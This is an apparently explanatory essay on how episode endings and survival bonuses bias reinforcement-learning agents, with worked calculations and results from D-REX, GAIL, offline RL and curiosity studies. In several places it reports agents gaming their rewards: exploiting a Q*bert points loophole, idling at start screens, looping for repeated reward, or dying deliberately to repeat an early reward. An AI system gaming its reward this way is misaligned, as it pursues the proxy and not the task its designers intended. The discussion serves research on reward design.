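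Kostrikov and colleagues corrected the bias towards survival by learning a reward for the absorbing state instead of leaving it at zero. If the expert's episodes end at the goal, the algorithm can learn that ending there is good. However, the endings still reveal information about the task. According to the imitation library's documentation, the correction only lets every algorithm exploit that information equally well.

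The documentation recommends making every episode the same length. A constant reward then adds the same amount to every policy's return, so it gives the agent no reason to prefer one policy over another. By default, the library blocks reward-learning algorithms from training in tasks whose episodes vary in length.

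## How well does an agent score when it is paid only for staying alive?

A reward of 1 at every step contains no information about the game, so anything an agent learns from it must come from when episodes end. The agent's score therefore measures how much the done signal reveals about the task. The clearest test of this on Atari games is in the appendix to a paper about learning from demonstrations.

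### The live-long baseline

*Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019) introduced D-REX, a method that aims to train an agent to outperform a mediocre demonstrator. D-REX first trains a policy to copy the demonstrator (behavioural cloning), then replaces a growing share of the policy's actions with random ones. It assumes that the noisier versions play worse, and trains a reward network to match this ranking. It then uses PPO to train a new agent on the learned reward.

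A sigmoid function maps the reward to between 0 and 1 before PPO receives it, so the agent gets a positive reward at every step. Brown and colleagues were concerned that this alone might explain their Atari scores, so they trained agents in the same way but with a reward of +1 at every step. They called this the live-long baseline. Each agent trained for 50 million frames. The scores for D-REX and the baseline are averages over 20 games from the best of three training runs.

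| Game | Demonstrator, average | Demonstrator, best | D-REX | Live-long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,524 | 2,216 | 7,220 | 5,584 |
| Breakout | 34.5 | 59 | 94.7 | 68.9 |
| Enduro | 85.5 | 134 | 247.9 | 0 |
| Pong | 3.7 | 14 | −9.5 | −5.3 |
| Q*bert | 770 | 850 | 22,544 | 17,074 |
| Seaquest | 524 | 720 | 801 | 1 |
| Space Invaders | 538.5 | 930 | 1,122.5 | 624 |

The live-long agent beat the demonstrator's average score in four of the seven games and the demonstrator's best score in three. It scored about three-quarters as much as D-REX in Beam Rider, Breakout and Q*bert, and a little over half as much in Space Invaders.

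These results are less impressive than they look, because the demonstrators were PPO agents that Brown and colleagues had deliberately stopped training early. Reporting the best of three runs also inflates the scores of both the live-long agent and D-REX. A known loophole that gives a player almost unlimited points may explain much of the live-long agent's Q*bert score. Brown and colleagues say that D-REX exploited the loophole. They don't say whether the live-long agent did, but it scored 20 times as much as the demonstrator did in its best game.

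The live-long agent scored almost nothing in Enduro, a racing game, and Seaquest, where the player commands a submarine. Brown and colleagues explain that a player can do nothing in either game and the episode will continue for an arbitrarily long time. Doing nothing is therefore an optimal policy when the reward is 1 per step, so the agent may have learned its objective perfectly despite its low scores.

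Early versions of D-REX had a similar problem. The learned reward often included a small bonus for staying alive, and the agent sometimes sat at the start screen collecting it. Brown and colleagues fixed this by adding four recordings of a player doing nothing for 500 steps and ranking them below all the others. They acknowledge that this builds some knowledge of the games into the reward.

Pong is the only game in which the live-long agent beat D-REX, but both lost to the built-in opponent on average, while the demonstrator won. A 21–0 win takes 21 rallies and a 21–20 defeat takes 41, so an agent rewarded for each step can get more reward from a close game than from a quick win.

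### Is survival enough in Breakout?

Burda and colleagues say that a reward of +1 for every step alive is enough for a high score in Breakout, but they don't report any scores. The live-long agent's score of 68.9 partly supports their claim. It is twice the demonstrator's average and higher than the demonstrator's best game, so a survival reward does teach an agent to return the ball. It is doubtful that 68.9 is a high score, though, since D-REX reached 94.7 with a reward learned from the same mediocre demonstrator. The agents trained by Burda and colleagues played far more games in parallel, and a survival reward might have produced a higher score in their setup.

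The agent's score could depend heavily on whether the done signal arrives after each lost life or only after the last one, which Brown and colleagues do not specify. If it arrives after each life, the agent can easily connect a missed ball with the loss.

The Breakout score may also depend on whether the agent or the software launches the ball. Brown and colleagues note that a Breakout player has to release a new ball after missing one, and that some cloned policies got stuck because they never did. A live-long agent could prolong the game forever by not releasing the ball. The agent in the table evidently kept playing, perhaps because the software launched the ball or because the agent never discovered that it could wait. Breakout may therefore be closer to Enduro than its score suggests.

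### A robot that earns points for standing up

Roboticists often include a survival bonus on purpose. *HuMBLE* (2026), a project on humanoid walking, gives its robot a constant reward at every step to discourage it from ending episodes early and to keep the total reward positive.

Kostrikov and colleagues found that a bonus of this kind can account for much of an agent's success in imitation learning, even when nobody intends it to. They used Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning (GAIL) with a reward of −log(1 − D), where D is the discriminator's estimated probability that the behaviour came from the expert. In one test, an untrained discriminator always gave 0.5, so the agent received a reward of 0.69 at every step, the same constant as in the gridworld tests described earlier.

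Hopper is a simulated one-legged robot whose episode ends if it falls. An agent rewarded only for staying alive scored about 1,000 on it, roughly a third of the expert's score. The agent saw no demonstrations, yet it did better than behavioural cloning, which learns directly from them.

Hopper's scoring helps to explain this result. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Misra and colleagues, 2023) gives the formula as 1 point per step for staying alive, plus the forward speed, minus a small penalty for effort. Episodes in the paper's experiments last at most 1,000 steps, so a robot that stood upright in place for a full episode would score about 1,000. Kostrikov and colleagues do not describe how their agent moved, but it could have earned its entire score without hopping. Hopper's score is partly a count of steps survived, so it exaggerates how much of the task a survival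 reward can teach. The Atari scores are a fairer test because most of those games give points for doing something beyond staying alive.

### Giving the ending a value

A fully trained discriminator does not necessarily remove the survival bonus. Kostrikov and colleagues show this with an example whose three states are a start, a middle and a goal. The expert goes from the start to the middle and then to the goal, where the episode ends. Another agent goes to the middle, returns to the start, and then follows the expert's route.

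Half of each one's moves are from the start to the middle, so the discriminator cannot tell them apart on that move and gives it 0.5. The move to the goal makes up half of the expert's moves but a quarter of the other agent's, so its value is 0.5/(0.5 + 0.25), or two-thirds. Only the looping agent ever goes back, so that move gets 0. With natural logarithms, the rewards for these moves are 0.69, 1.10 and 0. For a discount factor of 0.99, the returns are

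Expert: 0.69 + 0.99 × 1.10 ≈ 1.78

Loop: 0.69 + 0 + 0.99² × 0.69 + 0.99³ × 1.10 ≈ 2.44

The loop gives a higher return because the agent collects the reward for the opening move twice. In general, one loop raises the return whenever the reward for the opening move exceeds (1 − γ²)/γ times the reward for the final move, which is only about 2% of the final reward when γ is 0.99.

Their remedy, Discriminator-Actor-Critic, learns a reward for the absorbing state. The program adds a flag to every observation, set to 1 in the absorbing state and 0 elsewhere, so that the discriminator can recognise this state. If the reward in the absorbing state is rₐ, everything after the last move is worth γrₐ/(1 − γ), or 99rₐ when γ is 0.99. Kostrikov and colleagues found that calculating this sum directly made training less stable, so they let the algorithm learn it by bootstrapping.

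If the absorbing state in the example also gives a reward of 0.69 per step, the expert gains about 1.35 in discounted reward by arriving two steps earlier than the looping agent. The loop gains only 0.66, so the expert's route is now better. With the same fix, the robot arm that had failed with a positive reward quickly learned to imitate the human demonstrations.

One learned value is not enough when an episode can end in several ways. Jena and colleagues instead proposed a "neutral" reward, log D − log(1 − D), which is positive when behaviour looks like the expert's, negative when it does not, and zero when D is 0.5. In their earlier example of a 10-step route, changing the reward for each wrong move from 0 to −1 lowers the return for looping from about 54 to 8.2, below the 9.6 for finishing.

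They compared the rewards in the five gridworlds described earlier, this time with trained discriminators and 1,000 expert demonstrations. The table shows how often the agents completed each task.

| Gridworld | Positive reward | Negative reward | Learned reward for the ending | Neutral reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 3% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| DoorKey | 0% | 100% | 83% | 100% |
| GoToDoor | 0% | 93% | 26% | 97% |
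| RedBlueDoors | 0% | 83% | 70% | 91% |
| DistShift | 0% | 85% | 76% | 97% |

With the positive reward, the survival bonus outweighed all 1,000 demonstrations. With the negative reward, the demonstrations could not raise the success rate in Empty, because agents given only a constant penalty had already solved it every time. In RedBlueDoors, the constant penalty alone had never worked, so the 83% success rate depended on the demonstrations.

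The agents with a learned reward for the ending opened the correct one of four doors in GoToDoor 26% of the time, about as often as random choice would. Jena and colleagues argue that this method cannot distinguish one ending from another. However, they tested their own version of Discriminator-Actor-Critic, which uses a different underlying algorithm from the original. Each percentage comes from only 60 test episodes, so the neutral reward's lead over the negative one in GoToDoor is about two episodes.

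### One algorithm with opposite biases

*DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020), a set of small tests for algorithms that learn from people, includes two tasks that isolate the effect of the reward's sign. In both, the agent can move back and forth between two states for ten steps or leave early and end the episode. The best policy is to stay in the task where every step is worth +1 and to leave at the first opportunity in the task where every step is worth −1.

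Researchers tested three publicly available implementations of GAIL, giving each one demonstrations by an optimal player. Two of them matched the expert when staying in the episode was best and did worse than random when leaving it was best. The third did the reverse. All three are meant to run the same algorithm, but the sign their programmers chose for the reward determined which task each could solve.

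An algorithm that learned from comparisons between pairs of clips gave erratic results. Because the clips were all the same length and every step had the same reward, no clip was ever better than another, and the learned reward stayed at its random initial values. Some runs matched the expert because those values happened to have the right sign, and others did no better than chance.

Freire and colleagues warn that this bias can make an algorithm look good on tasks where the bias happens to match the objective. For example, an algorithm could score high on Hopper because it learned from the demonstrations or merely because its rewards were positive.

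### Surviving with no reward at all

The survival bonus needs positive rewards, but Li and colleagues found agents that stayed alive without them. They trained the agents with offline reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm learns from a fixed set of recordings without trying any actions itself. They replaced the rewards in the recordings with zeros, with random numbers between 0 and 1, or with the true rewards multiplied by −1.

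The table shows some results for ATAC, one of the five algorithms tested. Scores are scaled so that a random policy gets about 0 and an expert about 100. Walker2d is a two-legged robot that can fall, and HalfCheetah is a running robot whose episodes always last 1,000 steps.

| Robot and recordings | Average in the recordings | True reward | Zero | Random | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, one mediocre policy | 44.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
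| Hopper, many different policies | 15.0 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| Walker2d, one mediocre policy | 62.0 | 86.8 | 76.6 | 76.8 | 72.7 |
| HalfCheetah, mediocre and expert policies | 64.4 | 91.5 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |

On the first set of Hopper recordings, agents trained on any of the wrong rewards did better than agents trained on the right one. They also stayed up for almost the full 1,000 steps, compared with an average of 457 in the recordings.

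An online survival bonus can't produce this result. If every reward is zero, living longer adds nothing to the return. Hopper's true reward is mostly positive, so negating it should make an online agent fall over as soon as possible. When Li and colleagues changed the rewards, they also removed the final step of each fall from the Hopper and Walker2d recordings, so the algorithm received no done signal for falling.

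They attribute the result to the combination of cautious algorithms and one-sided data. An offline algorithm cannot test new actions, so many such algorithms are pessimistic and assign a low value to actions that lead outside the recordings. The agent therefore tries to stay in situations that the recordings cover. When a robot falls, its recording stops, so the long recordings mostly show robots that stayed up. To stay within the recorded situations for as long as possible, the agent will copy the robots that stayed up.

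Li and colleagues demonstrate this in a gridworld with a key to reach and lava to avoid. Recordings in which the agent touches the lava stop early, while an agent that reaches the key can stay there forever. Their algorithm subtracts a penalty proportional to 1/√n for an action that appears n times in the recordings, and it treats a recording that stops early as having the lowest possible return. It found the key whether the rewards were zero, random or negated, while behavioural cloning failed.

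This mechanism can even favour finishing a task, whereas a positive survival bonus discourages finishing. In 15 tasks with a robot arm, the researchers marked success as a permanent state and cut off failed attempts after 500 steps. A pessimistic agent therefore treats success as the longest-lasting outcome. In a peg-insertion task, ATAC succeeded 92% of the time with the negated reward and 82% with the true one.

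The effect depends on both the data and the algorithm. HalfCheetah's recordings are all the same length, so the agent has no short failures to avoid, and in the table the wrong rewards roughly halve its score. When recordings come from many different policies, the agent can stay close to the recorded behavior in many ways, including bad ones. The CQL algorithm almost completely failed on Walker2d with the wrong rewards, except when the recordings came from an expert. The wrong rewards were not CQL's only problem, since it also did much worse with the true reward when the researchers removed the falls.

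Both online and offline, the agent learns from someone's decision about when an episode ends. Online, the agent receives that decision through the done signal, and it matters only if future rewards have some value. Offline, the decision shapes which recordings exist, so the agent can still learn from it when the done signal is hidden. Li and colleagues recommend testing offline algorithms with wrong rewards as well as the true one, to show how much of a score comes from the data. The live-long baseline serves the same purpose for online agents.

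### Which games give the most away?

Of the seven Atari games, the done signal leaks the most about the task in those where enemies or a moving ball will soon end the game unless the player responds well. In Beam Rider and Space Invaders, for instance, the skills that keep a player alive also help it score. An agent trained on the done signal alone can outscore a mediocre player in such games.

Rewarding only survival works poorly in games where a player can survive without making progress. In Enduro and Seaquest, the player can do this by doing nothing, and in other games by moving in circles. *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) gives Kangaroo as a game where an agent can circle forever, and recommends a limit of 30 minutes per episode partly for this reason. An agent rewarded only for survival could earn the maximum return in Kangaroo without approaching the goal.

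The discount factor also limits the leak. With a reward of 1 per step and γ = 0.99, an agent that will die in 500 steps, about half a minute of play, has a return of 99.3, compared with 100 for an agent that will never die. The agent therefore has almost no reason to prevent a death that far ahead. Pohlen and colleagues trained their agents with γ = 0.999, which would make the two returns 394 and 1,000, so a done signal would give an agent a strong reason to avoid dangers that develop slowly.

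Seven games are too few to estimate how many of the 48 in the 2018 curiosity study would have been easy with the done signal left in. But that study mainly compared its agents with a random player, a much lower standard than the demonstrators here. A survival reward would probably have been enough to match a random player in many of the games.

A curious agent with a done signal might also do better than the live-long agent in Enduro and Seaquest. The live-long agent gets as much reward for waiting as for playing. A curious agent's reward for waiting would shrink as it learned to predict what happens when it does nothing, so it would have a reason to start moving.

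## Why does a curious agent avoid death when it receives no death signal?

In the 2018 study of 54 environments, Burda and colleagues saw agents avoid dying even though their returns carried on into the next game. The survival bonus can't explain this because it arises only when returns stop at death. Their explanation is that death sends an agent back to a part of the game it can already predict, where it finds little curiosity reward. The reward it loses is the reset cost, which depends on how long and how familiar the opening of the game is.

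### The price of starting again

Suppose new territory pays a curiosity reward of 1 per step and the discount factor is 0.99. An agent that can keep finding new territory forever has a return of 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. If it dies, it first has to replay an opening of 100 steps that it knows well and that pays only 0.1 per step. Its return from the start of the game is

0.1 × (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰)/(1 − 0.99) + 0.99¹⁰⁰ × 100 ≈ 6.3 + 36.6 ≈ 43

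The 6.3 comes from the opening, and the 36.6 is the value of the new territory to an agent that must wait 100 steps to reach it. The agent therefore loses about 57 by dying.

For an opening of n steps, the general formula is

Reset cost = (new − old) × (1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ)

where "new" is the reward per step in new territory and "old" is the reward per step in the opening. The table shows how the cost changes with what comes after death.

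| What follows death | Return after death | Cost of dying |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, because the return stops | 0 | 100 |
| Familiar opening of 1,000 steps | 10 | 90 |
| Familiar opening of 100 steps | 43 | 57 |
| Familiar opening of 10 steps | 91 | 9 |
| Opening that pays 1 per step, like new territory | 100 | 0 |
| Opening of 100 steps that pays 1.2 per step | 113 | −13 |

Hiding the done signal hardly changes the agent's incentives when the opening is very long, since the agent loses 90 by dying instead of 100. But if the opening is very short, hiding the signal removes most of the reason to stay alive.

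The size of the loss from dying also depends on the discount factor. If γ is 0.999, a death that cuts off the return reduces it by 1,000, but a death followed by the 100-step opening reduces it by only about 86. The agent loses 0.9 on each of those 100 steps, so the total loss from a reset can't exceed 90 at any discount factor.

These figures assume the agent would otherwise have played forever. An agent that always dies after 100 steps of new territory loses less by dying early. Its return is about 76 when it reaches new territory and 34 when it is back at the start, so an early death lowers its return by about 42.

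The agent may also get a curiosity reward for the death itself. If that reward is d, the agent should avoid death only when

d + γV(start) < V(playing on)

where V is the expected return. In the example with the 100-step opening, d would have to be above about 57 to make dying worthwhile, which is 57 times the reward for an ordinary step in new territory.

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, make a similar argument with an imaginary player called Alice, who is attempting a difficult manoeuvre to reach what she suspects is a secret room. She will probably get a game over, but she will learn a lot if she succeeds. If her return stopped at game over, she might be too cautious. Her real loss if she fails is the time it takes to replay the beginning, which she now finds less interesting.

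Suppose the secret room is worth 200 and Alice's current surroundings are worth 100. If her return stops at death, she should try the manoeuvre only when her chance of dying is below 50%. If death instead sends her back to the 100-step opening, that threshold rises to about 64%.

### Breakout, Pong and Mario

In Breakout, the pattern of remaining bricks grows more complicated as the ball strikes them, which Burda and colleagues say makes the agent more curious. When the agent runs out of lives, the game restores a uniform wall that the agent has seen many times. The researchers conclude that the agent tries to stay alive to avoid this reset.

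However, the full wall comes back only after the last of the five lives, so the main effect of an earlier miss is to bring the end of the game closer. Suppose each life lasts 100 steps and the final reset lowers the agent's return by 57, as in the example. Missing the first ball immediately would bring the reset forward from 500 steps away to 400. With γ = 0.99, this would raise the discounted loss from about 0.4 to 1.0, compared with the full 57 for missing the last ball.

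If the agent stays alive to avoid a reset, it should play more carefully on its last life than on its first. It can tell them apart because Breakout shows the number of lives on the screen. If it instead returns the ball solely to see bricks break, it should play about equally well on all five lives. Burda and colleagues report the average length of whole episodes but not of individual lives, so their results don't show which explanation is right. Even a comparison of lives would be imperfect, because a single network plays all five and might apply what it learns on the last life to the others.

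In Pong, a curious agent should lose little reward by restarting. Each new point begins with a serve, just as each game does, so a restart takes the agent somewhere only slightly more familiar than where it was. The curious agents' long games therefore more likely came from the reward for watching the ball than from avoiding the loss from restarting.

Mario is at the other extreme. The program for *Dynamic Bottleneck*, a 2021 project that appears to build on the 2018 code, always starts Mario at Level 1-1. If the 2018 agents did the same, an agent that died several levels into the game had to repeat thousands of familiar steps. It would then have lost almost as much reward as if its return had stopped at death, so hiding the done signal would have made little difference to how strongly it avoided dying.

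### The reward for the fatal step

An agent's curiosity reward for dying depends on the observation the program returns next. When a game ends, the *Dynamic Bottleneck* program immediately restarts it and returns the first screen of the new game, so the agent never sees the last screen of the old one. *Dynamic Bottleneck* has its own curiosity formula, but the 2018 formula rewards the error in predicting the next observation, and the 2018 code makes no exception for the end of a game. Under the 2018 formula, the agent's reward on the fatal step is therefore its error in predicting the opening screen.

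This error could be large at first, because the opening screen may look nothing like the one before it. It should shrink as the prediction network learns to recognise when a game is about to end. That is fairly easy in Breakout, because just before the end the agent is on its last life and the ball is already below the paddle. It is much harder when a time limit ends the game, because the screen doesn't show how many steps the agent has played. Restarts after a time limit should stay surprising, but they happen at most once every 4,500 steps.

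Deaths that depend on chance create a stranger incentive. Suppose that the agent dies on the next step with probability p, and that the features of the opening screen are a squared distance D from those of the screen it would otherwise see. The prediction with the smallest average squared error lies between the two. It gives a reward of (1 − p)²D if the agent dies and p²D if it survives, so the expected reward is

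p(1 − p)²D + (1 − p)p²D = p(1 − p)D

The expected reward is zero if the agent is certain to die or certain to survive, and it is highest, at D/4, when the chances are even. An agent rewarded for prediction error therefore has some reason to seek situations in which it can't tell whether it will live. In the 100-step example, an agent that takes a 50% chance of dying loses about 28 on average, so the gamble would be worthwhile only if D were above about 112. With a 10-step opening, the average loss is only about 4.3, and D would need to be above about 17.

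### When death costs nothing

The reward the agent loses in a reset comes from the difference between two reward rates, so narrowing that difference weakens the agent's reason to stay alive.

Varying the starting point would do this most directly. If the program generated a new level for every episode, or started the agent at a random point in the game, the opening might be no more familiar than the place where the agent died. If the opening were more surprising than the rest of the game, the agent would have a reason to die, as in the last row of the table.

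The 2018 experiments had little variety of this kind. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* did not use random starts, according to its listed settings. The *Dynamic Bottleneck* program does nothing for up to 30 frames at the start of an Atari game, which changes the opening by at most half a second. Neither of the 2018 papers reports an experiment that changes where the agent restarts, so how much a reset reduces the agent's curiosity reward in these games is inferred rather than measured.

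Dying would also not reduce the agent's curiosity reward if the agent could never learn to predict the game's opening. In their work on random network distillation, Burda and colleagues used "sticky actions", where the game has a 25% chance of repeating the agent's previous action instead of carrying out the new one. They trained one agent on the game score plus a reward for errors in predicting the next screen. In Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which the player explores rooms full of traps, the agent ended up moving back and forth between two rooms. It could never be sure whether its next step would take it across the boundary, so the prediction error stayed high.

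If an agent like this finds its source of surprise close to the start, it loses little by dying because the walk back is short. If the source is far from the start, the agent has to stay alive to keep using it. The long walk back can therefore lead an agent to avoid death even after it has stopped exploring, so a long life is not good evidence of exploration.

Dying also stops reducing the agent's reward once its curiosity has run out everywhere. If new territory and the opening both give a reward of 0.1 per step, the agent loses nothing by going back to the opening. Dividing the rewards by their standard deviation, as the 2018 agents did, can increase both but can't create a difference between them. An agent's death avoidance could therefore fade late in training, even if it was strong earlier.

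The opening could also become surprising again. An agent that rarely died would rarely see it, so a prediction network trained only on recent play might get worse at predicting it. The time limit makes this less likely because it occasionally sends even a perfect player back to the start.

Finally, the loss from a reset can influence only endings that the agent can delay. In a game that ends after a fixed time, the agent returns to the start on schedule whatever it does, so its actions don't change when the loss occurs.

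Score rewards, unlike curiosity rewards, are worth the same every time an agent collects them. Burda and colleagues warn that if the score return continued past game over, an agent could collect a reward near the start, end the game deliberately and repeat. They therefore cut off the score return at game over but let the curiosity return continue. A curious agent is less likely to get stuck in this loop, because each repetition makes the opening more predictable and so less rewarding.

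According to OpenAI, a bug that set an array to zero once made score returns continue from one game into the next, and the researchers noticed only because the estimated value of future points looked "suspiciously periodic". OpenAI does not explain the pattern, but an estimate that included points from the next game would probably rise and fall as games restarted.

### Dancing with skulls

Random network distillation (RND) rewards an agent for reaching screens unlike those it has seen often. It uses two networks that receive the same screen. One has random weights that never change, and the other learns to copy its output. The reward is the squared error of the copy:

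iₜ = ‖f̂(xₜ₊₁) − f(xₜ₊₁)‖²

Here f is the fixed network, unlike in the earlier formula, and f̂ is the network that learns to copy it. The copy is usually more accurate on screens that resemble the training data. Burda and colleagues tested this with images of handwritten digits. They trained the copying network mostly on zeros, with a varying number of examples of another digit, and its error on new images of that digit fell as the number of examples rose.

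RND's reward doesn't depend on predicting what will happen next, so it removes the incentive to seek out situations where the agent may or may not die. The observation after the fatal step is the opening screen, which is one of the most familiar in the game, so the reward for that step should be small even if the game over was unexpected.

Losing a life is another matter. Burda and colleagues plotted the RND reward through one episode of Montezuma's Revenge, in which the agent passed through 17 rooms and picked up a torch for the first time. They matched many of the spikes in the reward to events in the game:

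| Event | Number of spikes |
|---|---|
| Narrowly escaping an enemy | 8 |
| Losing a life | 4 |
| Passing a difficult obstacle | 3 |
| Picking up an object | 2 |

The researchers link one spike to both a lost life and an object, so it counts twice. The largest spike came from the torch, which was new to the agent. The smaller spikes came from fairly rare events that the agent had already experienced several times, so losing a life could still earn the agent a bonus after it had lost many.

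This conflicts with the idea that curious agents find death boring, but less than it seems to. An agent that loses a life in Montezuma's Revenge but has others left does not return to the start of the game, so it gets the bonus with little or no setback. The graph also covers only one episode, and it shows the size of the rewards, not whether the agent had learned to die to get them.

The agents learned to seek danger. Burda and colleagues noticed that an RND agent often collected all the points it knew how to get reliably, then kept playing with hazards. In Montezuma's Revenge, it jumped back and forth over a moving skull, moved in between laser gates, and got on and off disappearing bridges. They call this "dancing with skulls" and saw similar behaviour in Pitfall!, another game with many hazards. They suggest that dangerous positions are hard to reach and therefore rare in the agent's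 experience, so the agent continues to get more reward for them than for safe ones.

These agents were also learning from the score, and their score returns stopped at game over. But an agent that has already collected every point it knows how to get has little score to lose by dying. Its behaviour at that stage mostly reflects the RND reward.

A small calculation shows why an agent might take such risks when its curiosity returns continue after death. Suppose the safe parts of the game now pay 0.1 per step, while staying near the skull pays 0.5 but carries a 5% risk of game over at every step. With γ = 0.99, staying safe forever is worth 10. The value of dancing depends on what follows game over:

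- If the return stops, dancing is worth 0.5/(1 − 0.99 × 0.95) ≈ 8.4, so the agent should stay safe.
- If the agent replays a 100-step opening at 0.1 per step and then goes back to the skull, dancing is worth about 19.7, so it should take the risk.

An agent can thus have a reason to avoid death and still spend most of its time near things that could kill it. Repeatedly jumping over a skull also takes some skill at surviving. Burda and colleagues do not count how often the dancing agents died, so it is unclear how much risk the agents were taking. Either way, the RND agents show that low reward at the start of a game does not make an agent cautious in general.

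### Does removing the done signal remove the bias?

Burda and colleagues removed the done signal because they did not want to bias an agent meant only to explore. With the signal, every death reduces the agent's return if rewards are positive, even in a game whose openings are always new. Without it, the reduction depends on what the agent has already learned to predict, and it can fall to zero.

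But the designer chose the reset as well as the done signal. If Breakout kept its half-demolished wall after a game over, the same curious agent would have much less reason to keep the ball in play. Restoring the wall penalises failure through the screens the agent sees instead of through a done signal. When success ends the episode, the reset can penalise success in the same way. In the 2017 Doom task, a curious agent would have had a reason to avoid the vest even without a done signal, provided that the reset took it back to rooms it knew well.

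The reset is arguably part of the game, like its walls and enemies, and any explorer, including Alice, would have to replay the opening. This is a good reply to the charge that the training algorithm gives the agent hidden information, but it doesn't explain how much of the agent's score comes from exploring. An agent that keeps returning the ball to avoid seeing the old wall again collects points as a result of avoiding death, just as an agent with a survival bonus does.

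The screen can also reveal information about the task. The *Dynamic Bottleneck* program shrinks the whole Atari picture without cropping it, so the agent still sees any score or life counter on the screen. Machado and colleagues advised against using the life counter to end training episodes, but an agent that can see the counter may learn on its own to protect its last life.

A visible score can affect the curiosity reward directly, as the flashing scoreboard in Bowling probably did. An experimenter could test for this by covering the score and lives and retraining the agent. Neither of the 2018 papers reports such a test, so it is unclear how many of the other Atari results depended on the display.

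For Mario, the *Dynamic Bottleneck* program instead resizes the picture to 110 rows and discards the top 18, where Super Mario Bros. shows the score, coins and time remaining. If the 2018 agents saw the same cropped picture, the score display can't have helped them discover 11 levels, although the long way back from Level 1-1 still could have.

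## Does hiding the end of the episode make agents explore more?

An agent loses less by dying when its curiosity return continues into the next game, so it should be more willing to risk a game over to see something new. In 2018, Burda and colleagues tested this in Montezuma's Revenge by training agents on curiosity alone, with returns that either stopped at game over or continued past it. The agents whose returns continued found more rooms. In 2022, however, agents trained with a method called BYOL-Explore found even more rooms with returns that stopped at game over.

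### Rooms found on curiosity alone

The first level of Montezuma's Revenge has 24 rooms, and its rewards can be hundreds of steps apart even for a perfect player. The agents' only reward was the random network distillation (RND) bonus, which is the error one network makes when predicting the output of a fixed, random network.

RND gives a cleaner test than next-screen prediction error. Burda and colleagues list four causes of prediction error: the network has seen few similar examples, the outcome is random, the network lacks the information or capacity it needs, or training failed to find a good solution. Only the first indicates novelty. RND avoids the second and third because the fixed network always gives the same output for the same screen and the other network can imitate it. An agent stuck at a source of random outcomes would find few rooms with either kind of return, which would hide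 any difference between the two returns.

The researchers ran each setting five times, for about 2 billion frames per run. An episode ended at game over, not at each lost life. They counted the different rooms each agent found during training and recorded its average score per game. The agents never received the score.

The agents with non-episodic returns did best on both measures. They found more rooms with a discount factor of 0.999 than with 0.99, and one run with 0.999 reached 21. Four of the five runs in that setting had a best score of 6,700. Their scores were not consistently high, because an agent has no reason to keep picking up the same objects once this has become familiar.

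Burda and colleagues plot the episodic agents' results but give no numbers, and they describe the difference only as clear. Five runs is a small number for this game. When they repeated another of their experiments with ten random seeds, the results changed a lot. They think this is probably because a run's outcome depends heavily on a few choices, such as whether the agent goes left or right from the first room. The direction of the difference is more certain than its size, since non-episodic returns also did better in their preliminary experiments with curiosity alone.

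The August 2018 study claimed that many Atari games become too simple if agents receive the done signal. Montezuma's Revenge is evidently not one of them, because agents scored lower with the signal than without it. A player has to get past traps and collect keys to score in the game, so learning to stay alive achieves little by itself.

### Why caution can cost an agent new rooms

Burda and colleagues explain the result with the Alice argument that an agent whose return stops at game over may be too cautious to try a risky route. In the earlier example, with a discount factor of 0.99, a secret room worth twice Alice's current surroundings justified a 50% risk of game over if her return stopped at game over and a 64% risk if it continued.

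The gap widens as the discount factor rises. With 0.999, her surroundings are worth 1,000, the secret room 2,000, and a restart with a 100-step opening about 914. A return that stops still justifies a risk of only 50%. A return that continues justifies any risk below

1,000 / (2,000 − 914) ≈ 92%

The replay takes 100 steps in both cases, but that delay matters less to an agent that looks further ahead. This would explain why the non-episodic agents found more rooms with a discount factor of 0.999. The effect may be weak, though, because Burda and colleagues say elsewhere in the same paper that raising the discount factor made no significant difference in these runs.

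The argument is weaker in games with several lives when the discount factor is low, because a failed jump may lose only one life. With a discount factor of 0.99, losing the game 500 steps from now counts only 0.7% as much as losing it immediately, so an episodic agent has almost no reason to be careful until its last life. With a discount factor of 0.999, it counts 61% as much.

A done signal can therefore make an agent both live longer and explore less. The survival bonus rewards every extra step, even in a safe corner, and an agent that tries to pass a trap to reach a new room risks losing all its future bonuses. The comparison in Montezuma's Revenge supports the claim about exploration, but it doesn't show that the episodic agents lived longer, because Burda and colleagues report rooms and scores but not deaths or episode lengths. The evidence that a done signal prolongs life comes from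 the mathematics and from experiments such as the live-long baseline.

In some games, caution helps exploration. *Curiosity in Hindsight* (Jarrett, Tallec and colleagues, 2022) describes Bank Heist as a game in which an agent has to survive to see new cities. The agent must destroy police cars and rob banks so that it can refuel as it leaves each city. Stopping the return at death might do little harm to exploration in this game, and could even help.

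The same conflict between one episode and the long run appears in *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (2020). Zheng, Oh and colleagues trained a network to produce rewards for a series of beginner agents, and judged it by the extrinsic reward an agent collected either in one episode or over a lifetime of many episodes. The lifetime objective worked better in three of their four gridworld tasks.

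In one of these tasks, the agent chooses between objects whose values stay fixed for its lifetime. Object A is worth between −1 and 1 (0 on average), and object C between 0 and 0.5 (0.25 on average). A third object is never worth taking. An agent judged on a single episode should therefore take C. An agent that tries both and then always takes the better one averages about 0.40 per episode from then on. Trying A instead of C lowers its reward by 0.25 on average, which it recovers within two more episodes.

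Zheng and colleagues explain that the episodic objective penalises the episode in which the agent tries A and does badly, even though the agent learns something useful from it. Alice faces a similar penalty. But Zheng and colleagues' experiment doesn't test the done signal in curiosity-driven agents, since the returns they compared came from the task's own rewards and each agent still learned its policy from episodic returns.

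### Combining curiosity with the score

When agents learn from the score as well, Burda and colleagues let only the curiosity return continue past game over, to prevent the loop described earlier, in which an agent collects an early reward, dies and repeats. Suppose a reward of 1 lies 50 steps from the start, the agent can die 10 steps after collecting it, and later rewards are 300 steps apart. With a discount factor of 0.999, the two strategies are worth:

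| Strategy | Score return continues after death | Score return stops at death |
|---|---|---|
| Collect the first reward, die and repeat | 16.3 | 0.95 |
| Stay alive and collect every reward | 3.7 | 3.7 |

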